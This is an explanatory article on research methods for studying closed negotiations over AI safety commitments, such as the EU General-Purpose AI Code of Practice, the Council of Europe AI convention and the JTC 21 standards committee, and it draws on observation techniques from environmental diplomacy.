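# How researchers study closed negotiations over AI safety commitments

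## What is closed in AI governance negotiations, and what researchers want to know

AI safety commitments are promises about how companies will test, secure and release AI systems, and about how governments will check on them. Some become law or technical standards, but many are voluntary pledges with no penalty attached. People mostly negotiate the wording in meetings that outsiders cannot attend. A negotiation counts as closed when outsiders lack access to the meetings, the papers, the list of participants, or all three. Political scientists, lawyers and sociologists study these negotiations because a finished text contains the terms of a deal but almost nothing about the bargaining, such as who asked for a safeguard, who weakened it, or what anyone got in exchange.

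### Where the bargaining happens

The most visible negotiations are over direct deals between governments and groups of companies. In July 2023 the White House announced, in *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had made commitments that included promises to test their systems before release and to protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The announcement gave a few details of the process. President Biden and Vice President Harris had met the heads of four of the companies in May, the companies had asked for a further meeting on cybersecurity, and the administration had consulted twenty other governments. The announcement did not identify who drafted the commitments. An Associated Press story published by PBS, *White House sets AI safeguard agreements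 with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), described the safeguards as "brokered" by the administration, which could be true whichever side drafted them.

A larger group followed in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments. Sixteen companies promised to set thresholds for severe risk and, as Infosecurity Magazine reported in *AI Seoul Summit*, to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not stay below them. They left the thresholds to be worked out in later talks with governments and others. Four developers had agreed at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park to open their systems for testing before release, but Computer Weekly, in *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, relayed a Politico report that three of them had yet to give the British testers that access by the time of the Seoul summit. A record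 of the talks would help settle whether those three had broken a promise or made a narrower one than the public thought.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November 2026, is a recent deal of the same kind. A Haber, a Turkish broadcaster, in *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), took the list of signatories from the Canadian prime minister's office:

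- the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway;
- executives of Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia;
- four civil society organisations, LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Ifri.

They promised a common framework for evaluating advanced models, a public repository for results that are not sensitive, and early warnings about serious incidents. The developers among them also agreed to let qualified independent experts evaluate their models and to set up ways of shutting them down, according to *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), a report in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color based on a communiqué from the French presidency. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, as BetaKit noted in *Government of Canada signs international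 declaration on AI safety and security*. The commitments are not binding. In Global News's *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*, Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, said he had nothing against the contents but that they would never work without regulators to follow up.

Standards committees are slower and far more technical. In the EU, the Commission can request a harmonised standard. Once the Commission cites that standard in the Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the law. JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, drafts the standards for AI.

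EU legislation takes shape in trilogues, informal meetings between representatives of the European Parliament, the Council (the member states' governments) and the Commission. According to Courthouse News, negotiators usually work from a table with four columns. The first three show the original proposal, the Parliament's position and the Council's position, and the fourth shows the compromise text under discussion. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, went through this process in 2023. States also negotiate treaties on AI, such as the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, which opened for signature in September 2024.

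Public authorities also organise drafting processes around a single document. The leading example is the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Neither the Parliament nor the Council had proposed such a code in its opening position; negotiators added it during a trilogue.

### How the Code of Practice came about

The AI Act puts broad duties on every provider, meaning a company that develops a general-purpose AI model and places it on the market. The duties applied from August 2025, but European standards to spell them out often take three years or more to develop. In their guide to the process, the policy researchers Farrell and Emborg (2025) describe the Code as a stopgap until the standards are ready, a voluntary document that providers can sign to show compliance.

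The AI Office, a Commission department, ran the process and picked thirteen independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. The groups covered transparency and copyright, the assessment of systemic risks, technical measures against those risks, and companies' internal governance. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical measures, and Marietje Schaake, a fellow at Stanford, chaired the one on internal governance. The chairs drafted the text, working unpaid and under a duty of confidentiality.

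| Date | Step | Who had access |
|---|---|---|
| 30 July 2024 | Call for participants; public consultation opens | Anyone with a stake; 427 submissions |
| 30 September 2024 | Kick-off plenary, online | Nearly 1,000 registered participants |
| 23 October 2024 | First provider workshop | Providers, chairs and vice-chairs, AI Office |
| 14 November 2024 | First draft | Public |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft | Public |
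| Week of 13 January 2025 | Working group meetings | Plenary participants |
| Week of 20 January 2025 | Provider workshops; chairs meet a subgroup of the AI Board | Providers; member states' representatives |
| 27 January 2025 | Summary plenary | Plenary participants |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft | Public |
| 17–28 March 2025 | Working groups, provider workshops, summary plenary | As in January |
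| 3 July 2025 | Closing plenary | Plenary participants |
| 10 July 2025 | Final text | Public |

Even the plenaries, the most open meetings in the process, restricted attendance. The European Commission, in *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), explained that the first one had a "working character" and was open only to eligible stakeholders who had registered by 25 August. Each organisation could send one representative to each working group. Providers could also reach the chairs through their own workshops, and Farrell and Emborg also mention a single separate workshop for civil society. The drafters missed the Act's deadline of 2 May 2025 by more than two months.

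The final text contains twelve commitments in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies as signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, plus xAI, which signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta did not sign, and as of August 2025 no company based in China had signed.

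### Four things that can be closed

At least four parts of a negotiation can be closed to outsiders: the meetings, the papers, the participant list, and the reasons for a decision. Each can be closed while others stay open, and a researcher's choice of method depends a good deal on which ones are closed.

The working groups for the Code of Practice met in private, but the central documents were public. A journalist could download all three drafts and compare them.

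In trilogues, by contrast, the three participating institutions are known, but they have tended to withhold the column of their working tables that contains the compromise text. Emilio De Capitani, a Brussels resident, asked the Parliament for the tables on a law about Europol, the EU police agency, and the Parliament refused part of the request while the talks were running. It released the documents in 2016, after the procedure had closed. The EU General Court, in *De Capitani v Parliament* (2018), then held that no general presumption of secrecy protects such tables. Access Info, which campaigns for the right to information, pointed out that institutions must now weigh each request on its own facts but need not publish anything without a request.

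The Chatham House Rule, named after the London think tank that adopted it in 1927, keeps the participants in a meeting confidential while letting the content out. Under Chatham House's published wording, people at a meeting may use the information they receive there, but may not reveal the identity or affiliation of the speakers or any other participant. RFF, a research institute that uses the Rule at its own events, summarises it the same way in *Chatham House Rule*. Where organisers want more secrecy, Chatham House suggests holding the event off the record.

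The provider workshops for the Code ran under this Rule. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) states that the AI Office would write high-level minutes and make them available to all plenary participants. Providers and chairs therefore heard the discussion, close to a thousand plenary participants could read a summary of it, and everyone else had the drafts. Under the Rule, a participant can tell a researcher that someone in the workshop called a requirement unworkable, but cannot name the company.

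The reasons for a decision can stay hidden even when the text and the signatories are public, as with the White House commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) traces three rounds of signing: seven companies in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. Between the first two rounds, the White House changed the scope from models more powerful than the current industry frontier to models more powerful than the signing company's own best model.

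The wording may well have changed because most of the September group, which included Adobe, IBM and Salesforce, had no models near the frontier and the old version would have bound them to very little. White House staff might have spotted the gap, an earlier signatory might have complained that rivals were being asked for less, or the newcomers might have asked for a promise that fitted them. Both wordings and all the names are public, but they fit each of these explanations equally well.

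### The questions, from easiest to hardest

Researchers want to know who was present at a negotiation, and for the Paris Call this is fairly easy to find out. ABC Color reported about fifty participants, including leaders from Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, the US Treasury secretary, and executives of seven companies, some of them by video. None of those four governments is on the list of signatories that the Canadian prime minister's office released. Ten companies signed, so at least three of them had no executive at the meeting. Attending is easily confused with signing, which is probably why Global News counted Japan among the first endorsers.

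A list of names doesn't show who proposed what, so a researcher needs minutes, written submissions, or an attendee who is free to talk. In the Code process, participants could comment at the meetings or in writing within two weeks, so many positions are recorded in writing. For proposals that providers made aloud in their workshops, the Rule bars attendees from revealing who made them.

Researchers also want to know what changed in the text. If the organisers publish drafts, this is easier to answer than the previous question, because anyone can compare two versions. It is one of the harder questions when outsiders get only a finished declaration, as they did when governments announced the Paris Call.

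Most of the interest is in who caused a change, especially among people worried about company influence over safety rules, and this is also where most of the mistakes happen. Suppose a large provider objected to a requirement in the second draft of the Code, and the requirement was gone by the third. According to the timeline in the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, between those two drafts the chairs also held working group meetings, met a subgroup of the AI Board, which represents the member states, attended a summary plenary and collected written feedback through a survey. All of this came before the deletion, so the timing alone doesn't show that the provider's objection caused it.

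Researchers also want to know why companies take the positions they do. Even a researcher who knows that a particular company got a testing clause removed may not know its reasons. The company might say the same thing in a meeting whether it was concerned about cost, feared liability, sincerely believed the test would not work, or wanted to burden a competitor. The people involved may give different reasons in public and in private, or remember different ones a year later.

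### Validity, reliability and explanation

Two terms from research methods help in judging answers to these questions. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports the conclusion someone draws from it. Reliability is the degree to which a second researcher would get the same result by applying the same procedure to the same material.

Wang and colleagues offer a clear case of the first. They broke the White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each, using only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, Apple lowest with 13%, and the average was 53%. On the security of model weights, 11 companies scored zero. A zero means that the researchers found too little public evidence, so it doesn't show that a company left its weights unprotected. Apart from one commitment on public reporting, the companies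 had never promised to publish such evidence, and a firm may have good security reasons to keep quiet about its defences. The scores are decent evidence about disclosure but much weaker evidence about conduct, a limit that Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) rates six AI governance arrangements on six qualities, such as legitimacy and accountability, using a scale from "strong" to "failing". One person made all 36 judgments, which raises a question about their reliability. Rost acknowledges that another analyst could reasonably disagree on the borderline ones, and publishes the criteria and evidence so that others can make their own ratings.

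Even a simple count of the Code's signatories can change with the date. Farrell and Emborg listed 25 in mid-August 2025, without Google. The European Commission's list of 21 includes Google and three other newcomers but lacks eight of the earlier names, so "the signatories" is ambiguous without a date. Two researchers who read the same list on the same day will get the same count, but both will be wrong if they treat it as a list of who shaped the text.

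The same gap separates a true description of a meeting from a true explanation of its outcome. Good minutes or a careful observer can provide an accurate description of what people said and did. An explanation also involves a claim about what would have happened otherwise, such as that a clause would have survived if a company had not objected. A transcript can't show this, so a researcher has to compare rival explanations and look for evidence that fits only one of them, such as a dated note showing that the chairs had decided to drop the clause before the company spoke.

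Sometimes the cause of a change never comes up in the negotiations. Signing the Code has advantages. Farrell and Emborg report that the Commission will focus its enforcement on whether signatories keep to the text and may count their commitments in their favour when it sets fines, while companies that don't sign can expect more requests for information. But a voluntary code is not worth much if the major providers refuse to sign it, and the chairs will have known that. They could have softened a requirement because they expected a refusal, before any provider had objected to it. A researcher with complete minutes of every workshop would find no objection and might wrongly conclude that the companies had no influence on that requirement.

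## Observing international negotiations: methods from environmental diplomacy and their use for AI

An observer at a negotiation can record who proposed a change and how the others responded. Most methods for doing this come from research on environmental treaties, because states negotiate those at large conferences that admit outsiders, including academics.

### How negotiations became field sites

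O'Neill and Haas (2019), in *Being There*, trace how researchers have used negotiations as study sites since the early days of global environmental politics, a field they describe as nearly fifty years old. Much of the older work relied on documents. Corson, Campbell and MacDonald (2014), in *Capturing the Personal in Politics*, criticised studies of treaty regimes for focusing on outcomes and relying on texts and second-hand accounts of meetings. They wanted researchers "in the room" because personal ties, rules on who may speak and corridor conversations all affect policy and are hard to reconstruct afterwards.

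Researchers have studied environmental negotiations through ethnography, which means spending time among people and recording what they do. Ethnographers traditionally stayed in one place for a year or more, far longer than a two-week conference. *Collaborative Ethnography of Global Environmental Governance* (Aykut, Braun and Rödder, 2024) explains how they came to study such events. In the 1980s ethnographers began to study international elites and networks, and after the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro huge conferences became the usual format for environmental politics. Researchers adapted by making short, focused visits, working in teams, following what happened online and studying how organisers staged the events.

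### From accreditation to field notes

Researchers first need access to the negotiations, which can take months to arrange. In *Participant Observation*, a chapter in a handbook on researching international organisations, Kimber and Maertens (2023) warn that a university may need to seek accreditation a year before a summit. In *Writing negotiations*, Vadrot, Dunshirn and colleagues (2025) thank the International Studies Association and the UN's ocean law office for letting their University of Vienna team into the UN talks on a high-seas treaty.

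According to *Direct Observation* (De Pryck and Rauch, 2023), another chapter of the same handbook, an organisation that gives a researcher a badge may restrict them to certain rooms or insist on approving the data before publication. Teams often have to sign a formal agreement, while a lone doctoral student may not have to. The approval requirement is the most worrying condition, since readers can't tell what the organisation cut.

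A researcher who gains access can't observe everything, because sessions run at the same time and people also negotiate over lunch. De Pryck and Rauch admit that researchers sometimes choose what to observe by gut feeling. A researcher can make the choice less arbitrary by following one paragraph of the draft. Negotiators put square brackets around wording they haven't agreed on, and the researcher notes who asks for the brackets, who offers an alternative and who keeps quiet. If the chair sends the paragraph to a smaller group, the researcher tries to attend that group too, and later compares the paragraph it returns with the one it received.

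*Participation at BBNJ negotiations matters* (Morgera, Snow and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Vienna group watched disputes in New York over the "common heritage of humankind", the principle that no state may claim an area or its resources for itself. The group used its notes to work out which states supported the principle and which opposed it.

Notes from several people are only comparable if everyone records the same things. The Vienna researchers therefore used a standard form for the actors, their statements and general observations, as Tessnow-von Wysocki and Vadrot (2024) explain in *Pathways of scientific input into intergovernmental negotiations*. Kimber and Maertens advise keeping what happened separate from what the researcher thinks it meant, and writing down even dull details, because a detail that seems trivial at first may look significant once it has come up several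 times.

No observer catches everything, because delegates speak fast and concentration drops when talks run into the night. In *PLOV 6*, an online newsletter, Bernard describes missing a statement by Bangladesh about a bird species while taking a photograph at talks on a wildlife treaty. Bernard was there to write the official-looking daily summary that many researchers later rely on, and filled the gap by asking the delegate to write down the name.

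A single observer at a large conference misses most of the sessions. Research teams therefore split up to cover parallel sessions, then meet to compare notes and argue about what they saw. Brosius and Campbell named this approach collaborative event ethnography in 2010. At the UN biodiversity conference in Nagoya that year, some members of a team watched states negotiate conservation targets while others followed the debates on market-based funding. Corson and colleagues report that the second group's notes helped to explain positions in the talks on targets. Poorer countries' stances on the targets had a lot to do with whether conservation money would reach them through governments or through markets.

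If five observers write up their notes separately and agree, that is decent evidence that they saw the same thing. Their agreement is much weaker evidence if they talked it over before writing, so a careful team finishes its individual notes before it meets.

### Watching and taking part

In direct observation, the researcher watches the talks without trying to influence them. In participant observation, the researcher also has a role in the talks, for example as an intern in the secretariat (the permanent staff who run the process) or as a member of a delegation. Maertens worked as a research assistant at the UN, and Kimber joined a civil society delegation and helped with its drafting and coordination. The table draws on De Pryck and Rauch for the direct observer and on Kimber and Maertens for the other roles.

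| Role | What the researcher can see | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Direct observer | Open sessions, side events, corridor talk | Closed doors; no internal drafts |
| Member of a civil society group | Lobbying, and how groups agree on a line | States and UN staff keep their own spaces private |
| Member of a government delegation | Negotiating strategy, and how officials write statements | Other states treat the researcher as one side's representative |
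| Intern or employee of the secretariat | Internal meetings, draft reports, disputes among staff | Divided loyalties; the staff's outlook rubs off |

Working in the secretariat particularly helps researchers find out who changed a text. They may see successive drafts and the comments on them, which are no longer visible once the organisation publishes a single version under its own logo.

Both methods suffer from reactivity, which means that people behave differently because they know someone is studying them. A silent academic at the back of a plenary probably makes little difference, since the delegates are already speaking to an audience of rivals, reporters and their own ministries. But in a group of fifteen, a delegate who wants to suggest a concession may hold it back or save it for a room without an observer.

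Another problem for participant observers is that their job is to influence the negotiations they study. A researcher who drafts a proposal for an NGO can hardly treat its success as an independent finding. Kimber and Maertens accept that researchers affect what they study and ask them to record how. They also point out that during a long stay people often forget why the researcher is there, which makes their behaviour more natural but weakens their consent.

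Researchers change their behaviour too. De Pryck and Rauch give the example of Mathilde Bourrier, who studied the World Health Organization's response to swine flu and Ebola. She later recognised that she had played down her interviewees' talk of internal struggles, partly to protect them and partly to keep her access. Readers could not have detected this if she had not admitted it.

### What observers found that documents had missed

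One of the best examples comes from the Nagoya conference, where states were negotiating a target for how much of the world's land and sea to protect. One of Costa Rica's negotiators also worked for Conservation International, a large American NGO, and his position matched the high targets that the NGO was promoting elsewhere at the conference. Corson and colleagues treat this as evidence that non-state groups influenced the outcome. It certainly shows a channel of influence that researchers would miss if they recorded him only as a "delegate of Costa Rica". It is less clear whether the NGO changed Costa Rica's position, because a government that already wanted a high target might have picked him for that reason.

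At the same conference, the researchers Rebecca Gruby and Lisa Campbell sat in on the daily strategy meetings of small island states from the Pacific. These states negotiated as one region in the official sessions, but in their own meetings they struggled to align their interests and relied on NGOs for much of the coordination. A researcher who read only the joint statements would have missed these difficulties and the NGOs' role.

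Other findings depend on attending a series of conferences. One team followed The Economics of Ecosystems and Biodiversity through three conferences. This initiative promotes putting economic values on nature. Conservation biologists challenged it at the first conference, in 2008. At Nagoya its backers presented it as a "paradigm shift", and politicians began rewriting their speeches in its language. By the 2012 UN conference in Rio, it was a slogan displayed across the city. The team tracked the change by noting, for example, who sat on which panel and how organisers set up the rooms. A researcher who attended only the Rio conference would have found the idea dominant, with little sense of how recently it had become so.

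The high-seas study is larger and closer to the questions that people ask about AI. Tessnow-von Wysocki and Vadrot studied how science entered the talks. They combined 70 interviews, 29 of them with state delegates, with field notes that the Vienna team took in person and online at the two-week sessions held between 2018 and 2023. The official participant lists were a poor guide to scientists' involvement, because they grouped scientists with environmental groups and businesses under "NGOs", and other scientists sat on national delegations. Some scientists also gave their findings to delegates, who presented the material in their own statements. Counting the scientists on the lists, or the statements they made in their own names, would therefore have underestimated their part in the talks. Counting company representatives at an AI negotiation could underestimate the companies' part in the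 same way.

### When the talks move to another room

The main weakness of observation is that delegates can move their bargaining to rooms that observers can't enter. The Climate Action Network, a coalition of environmental groups, complained about this during the UN climate talks in *On The Outside Looking In*, published in its newsletter, ECO, on 18 May 2012. It said that the rules of the talks favoured open sessions, but observers were often shut out of the real bargaining. It also said that its members had wandered the corridors of the conference venue and hardly spoken with negotiators. The network asked states to check that they had a compelling reason each time they closed a meeting.

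The high-seas talks followed a similar pattern, which makes the advocacy group's complaint more credible despite its obvious interest in complaining. Much of the bargaining took place in "informal informals", meetings without a public webcast in which only states could speak. Morgera and colleagues report that at the August 2019 session all the observers shared five seats in these meetings and had to negotiate among themselves over who would use them. The organisers also asked any researcher who got a seat not to link recorded statements to individual states, much like the Chatham House Rule.

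In March 2022 the organisers kept observers out of the building for the first week, citing Covid-19. About 20 researchers, many of them doctoral students, learned two weeks beforehand that they could only follow online. Morgera and colleagues doubt that the pandemic required such strict rules, since a UN environment meeting in Nairobi had admitted civil society as normal only days earlier. That comparison is inconclusive because local conditions may have differed. The pandemic can't explain all the limits on access. Tessnow-von Wysocki and Vadrot found that in the final two sessions, when attendance had returned to normal, states used small groups and consultations with the president that were closed to observers and not streamed.

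A few outsiders can stay in sessions that other observers must leave. The *Earth Negotiations Bulletin*, published by the International Institute for Sustainable Development, issues daily or weekly summaries of major environmental talks, and De Pryck and Rauch consider it relatively neutral. One of its writers, a lecturer at Cardiff University, has had insider access to more than 30 negotiations and describes "sitting in rooms that observers are asked to leave" in a profile on The Conversation. For researchers without accreditation, the *Bulletin* is often the best substitute for attending. Its writers depend on the goodwill of the people they report on, which presumably makes them discreet, and a researcher who writes for it has to decide how much of what they hear in those rooms can go into an academic article.

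States close a meeting because of what they expect to happen in it, so the sessions that researchers miss differ from the ones they see. Random closures would be a smaller problem, because the open sessions would still be a fair sample.

A hypothetical example shows how observing only open sessions can overstate NGOs' success. Suppose a treaty has 100 disputed passages, and states settle 80 in open sessions and the 20 most sensitive in closed ones. NGOs get their wording into 24 of the open passages and one of the closed ones. An observer in the open sessions calculates a success rate of 30%, but the overall rate is 25%, and the rate for the most sensitive passages is 5%. Attending more open sessions would make the researcher more confident in the 30% figure without correcting it.

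The error can also run in the opposite direction, because a government may find it easier to give in to an NGO's demand in private, where nobody can call it a retreat. Without another source on the closed sessions, such as later interviews with people who attended, a researcher can't tell in which direction the result is biased.

### Who could watch the Council of Europe write its AI convention

These methods can also be used outside environmental diplomacy, and the *Introduction* to a 2023 handbook edited by Hannah Hughes and Alice Vadrot recommends them for talks on health, nuclear weapons, security and trade. The best-documented test of access to AI negotiations is the Framework Convention on AI, which the Council of Europe negotiated between 2022 and 2024. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states and is separate from the EU.

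The Council of Europe's process started out fairly open. An expert committee did the groundwork from 2019 to 2021, and civil society observers took part in all of its meetings for two years, according to Verfassungsblog's *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy*. The committee's successor, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence, also opened its plenaries to many participants. The International Chamber of Commerce, a business organisation that attended, listed those entitled to come in *Second Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2022): the member states, six observer states including the United States and Japan, and international organisations, companies, and civil society and academic bodies that the committee had admitted. An academic with the right affiliation could therefore have observed the plenary directly. The secretariat also published a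 list of participants.

The official record of the September 2022 plenary, the Council of Europe's *2nd Plenary Meeting* (2023), shows that the committee moved the drafting to a new Drafting Group made up only of "potential Parties", meaning states and others that could join the treaty. Some delegations, unnamed in the record, had asked for a smaller format and wanted to publish a description of the draft only after agreeing on its main elements.

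The business observers' account differs: in ICC's *Third Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2023), the United States proposed the closed group, with support from Canada and the United Kingdom. According to ICC, the committee never formally approved the idea, but the minutes then presented it as approved. Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* relays a report by the news site Euractiv that makes the same claim and adds that the United States wanted to stop countries' positions from becoming public. Euractiv's anonymous sources also said that American pressure had led the secretariat to write the minutes that way.

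People who were in the same room disagree about whether a decision was made. ICC's report on the September meeting, written for its members soon afterwards, doesn't mention a drafting group. That is consistent with the view that nobody made a clear decision there, but ICC's representative may simply not have thought the point worth including. The official record is dated 13 January 2023, the last day of the next plenary, where the committee adopted it "as amended", so its final wording dates from after the quarrel had begun. Notes taken by a trained observer in September could have been very useful here.

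The quarrel took up part of the January plenary. Six organisations, among them AlgorithmWatch, Fair Trials and the Istanbul Bar Association, had written to the chair, the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider. They asked to join the Drafting Group or at least to watch it in silence. According to the Council of Europe's *3rd Plenary Meeting* (2023), four member states supported closer observation. Schneider's reply rested on several grounds:

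- the committee had already decided the matter in September;
- involving outside groups had never meant opening every step and every discussion to everyone;
- civil society, academics and industry had already contributed extensively at the expert stage;
- observers would still have a say, because a plenary would come before and after each drafting meeting, and participants would receive the new text and the reasons for changes within days.

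The committee kept its decision. According to ICC, Slovenia and Austria had been open to the observers' case until the United Kingdom and the EU argued for keeping the group closed and the others agreed. The excluded groups disputed the claim that this was normal practice. CAIDP, which had signed the letter, reports in *The CoE Convention on AI* that they told the participating states that closing the group went against the way the Council had drafted Convention 108+, its updated data protection treaty.

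None of the chair's reasons matched the one Euractiv reported. Both explanations could be true, since a state may want to keep its positions private while a chair defends the result on procedural grounds. But the arrangement the committee adopted did give the United States the privacy it reportedly wanted. A researcher in the plenary could compare the text before and after each drafting meeting and read an official reason for the changes, but could not see which state had asked for them.

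In 2023 the Drafting Group also began meeting outside the plenary weeks. The Council of Europe's *7th Plenary Meeting* (2023) mentions informal meetings in July and September and plans for two more, to be held online in November. The chair briefed the excluded delegations in October, and the committee scheduled the December drafting session before the plenary so that those delegations could respond to its results. Digital Watch's *9th Meeting of Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* notes that the committee also decided at the December meeting to publish the draft. By then the committee had gone through the text twice.

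A single researcher could have covered the Strasbourg plenaries, which lasted about three days and met in one place. Returning for each plenary and recording every statement in the same format would have worked as well as it did in New York. To see the drafting, however, a researcher would have needed a place on a potential party's delegation, which brings divided loyalties and duties of discretion.

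### AI summits and direct deals

Summits give researchers less to observe. The British government published the Bletchley Park declaration on 1 November 2023, the first of the summit's two days, so officials must have settled the wording beforehand. An academic with a pass could have watched ministers endorse the text and perhaps learned something in the corridors, but would have missed the bargaining. The fifty or so people at the Paris meeting of November 2026 were probably in much the same position. To observe the drafting of such a declaration, a researcher would need access to the officials' calls and emails in the preceding weeks, which a conference pass doesn't provide.

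Deals between a government and a few companies, such as the 2023 White House commitments, have no plenary to attend. Observing them directly is nearly impossible, and participant observation would mean working for one of the parties under a duty of confidentiality. Standards committees such as JTC 21 suit fieldwork much better because the same people meet repeatedly over successive drafts.

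## Fieldwork inside AI standards committees

JTC 21 holds no public sessions, so a researcher who wants to watch it draft a standard normally has to register as one of its experts and become a participant observer. Mélanie Gornet, a doctoral student working on AI regulation in Paris, and Hélène Herman, a doctoral student in sociology, did this in 2023. They published their study as *A peek into European standards making for AI* (Gornet and Herman, 2024), and Gornet included it as a chapter of her thesis, *From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (Gornet, 2025). The study appears to be the fullest account of the committee by researchers who attended its meetings.

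### How JTC 21 drafts a standard

CEN and CENELEC created the committee in June 2021. In 2023 the Commission asked them to deliver standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality and human oversight, by 30 April 2025, but they missed the deadline.

Most experts join through a national standards body, such as AFNOR in France. These bodies are private and usually charge an annual fee, though academics and small businesses are exempt. A few European associations, representing consumers, workers, environmental groups and small firms, can send people directly. Companies cannot, so a multinational registers employees with the national bodies of countries where it has offices.

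A draft then passes through roughly these steps:

1. A national delegation proposes a project at a plenary, and the countries agree to start it.
2. One of five working groups takes it on. A convenor runs the meetings, mostly online, and an editor builds the text from members' written contributions and comments.
3. Experts from each country meet about once a month to settle national comments and votes.
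4. The finished draft goes out for public enquiry. People in a member country can comment without belonging to its standards body, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The working group then holds meetings to resolve the comments.
5. The national bodies hold a formal vote, weighted by country. If the standard passes, the Commission assesses it and decides whether to cite it in the Official Journal.

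Every three months or so, the experts also meet in person for about three days. Only the heads of national delegations may speak at the opening and closing sessions, although they can let a colleague speak.

Between these formal votes, the committee works by consensus, which is hard to define. Gornet's interviewees described it as broad agreement without sustained opposition. Some put the threshold at about two-thirds of the countries, but the figure depends on the decision, and an objector is supposed to have good reasons. A determined minority therefore has a lot of leverage. Consensus decisions are also harder for an observer to study, because they leave no tally of who was for and against.

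### Getting in and what it costs

Gornet and Herman registered with AFNOR in January 2023 and began by attending its meetings. They then realised that most of the work was happening at the European level. In June 2023 they started attending Working Group 4, which was drafting the "AI trustworthiness framework", intended as the main standard for complying with the AI Act.

Academics may not pay a fee to take part, but the work takes time. The experts whom Gornet and Herman interviewed put the workload at anything from two hours a week to a full-time job. The owner of a small company spent about 300 hours a year on a single working group. Newcomers also have to learn many acronyms and document numbers, and several interviewees said that people often come to one meeting and never return. Universities rarely pay for travel to the plenaries, and academics can't count on getting grants. Standards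 don't carry their authors' names, so one academic felt that the work was putting their career at risk, whereas a researcher who studies the committee can publish the results.

The loss of neutrality is harder to measure. An expert belongs to a national delegation and is supposed to help write the text. But there is no penalty for staying silent, and most registered experts seem to do little more than follow the emails and report back to their employers, so a quiet researcher would hardly stand out. Gornet and Herman did take part in discussions, but in describing their methods they don't report what they said or whether it affected the draft.

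Joining through one country also affects whom a researcher gets to know. Ten of the 16 people interviewed had registered through AFNOR, which Gornet attributes to the interviewers' connections with the French delegation.

### What Gornet and Herman did and found

Gornet and Herman were members of Working Group 4, so they could see its register, which listed the name, email address and national body of 218 people. They looked up everyone's current job online and coded each person's national body, type of employer and employer's home country by hand. CEN-CENELEC's own classification had many gaps and put every kind of industry into one category.

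France had the most members, with 49, followed by Germany with 25, the United Kingdom with 20 and Italy with 13. The associations that can join directly had 12. Transnational companies, including the largest technology firms, employed almost a third of the members.

The interviews took place between April and October 2024 and lasted from thirty minutes to three hours. They were semi-structured: the interviewers covered the same themes with everyone but let the questions follow the conversation. The two researchers chose people from a range of employers, such as large technology companies, small firms, universities, consumer groups and public authorities. Six had a background in computer science, five in running standards projects, and five in fields such as law and philosophy or in representing interest groups. Only one person declined to be interviewed.

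The experts' experiences depended heavily on who employed them. Large companies pay their staff to attend and often send a team, while academics and people from small firms tend to work alone and fit the meetings around another job. One interviewee estimated that only about fifteen people were really active across all the working groups.

The most striking claims concern large companies. An academic described presenting a proposal and seeing people from seven countries raise their hands to object within ten seconds. The academic said all seven worked for the same company, under the same team leader. Two other interviewees reported similar behaviour. Some interviewees also accused large companies of dragging out discussions until other experts gave up, or of removing precise requirements so that the standard would commit them to very little.

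Experts from industry, by contrast, said that companies supply know-how and staff that nobody else can offer, and one said openly that standardisation is lobbying. Civil society groups also form alliances and plan their contributions. Some experts from both industry and civil society preferred standards that make a company document its decisions over standards that set technical limits. Computer scientists from universities were more likely to want technical detail.

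Gornet states that most of the findings come from interviews. The methods section gives the dates when the researchers began attending meetings, but not the number of meetings. Their direct experience mainly provides small corrections. For example, AFNOR's rules require experts to display their employer at national meetings, but Gornet notes that they rarely do. The researchers also heard conflicting versions of the same events and suspected that interviewees were using them to promote a position. The story of the seven raised hands is therefore decent evidence that some experts believe companies coordinate across delegations. A dated field note from someone who saw the hands go up and knew who employed the objectors would make the evidence much stronger.

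Gornet also acknowledges that the register covers only one of five working groups and includes everyone who signed up, active or not, and that the sample leans towards France. Gornet chose not to name the companies that interviewees complained about, arguing that the rules need fixing more than the companies do. This protects the sources but prevents others from checking whether the complaints concern one firm or several.

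In a separate chapter of the thesis, Gornet examines published standards on fairness in AI and finds that they stay at the level of general principles, much like the ethics charters that preceded them. This fits the interviewees' complaint about empty standards but doesn't confirm their explanation for it. Gornet attributes the vagueness to standards bodies avoiding hard moral choices, while some interviewees thought the technology was too immature for precise rules. All three explanations predict vague text, so only the committee's internal drafts and comments could help to separate them.

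### Other committees and other ways of studying them

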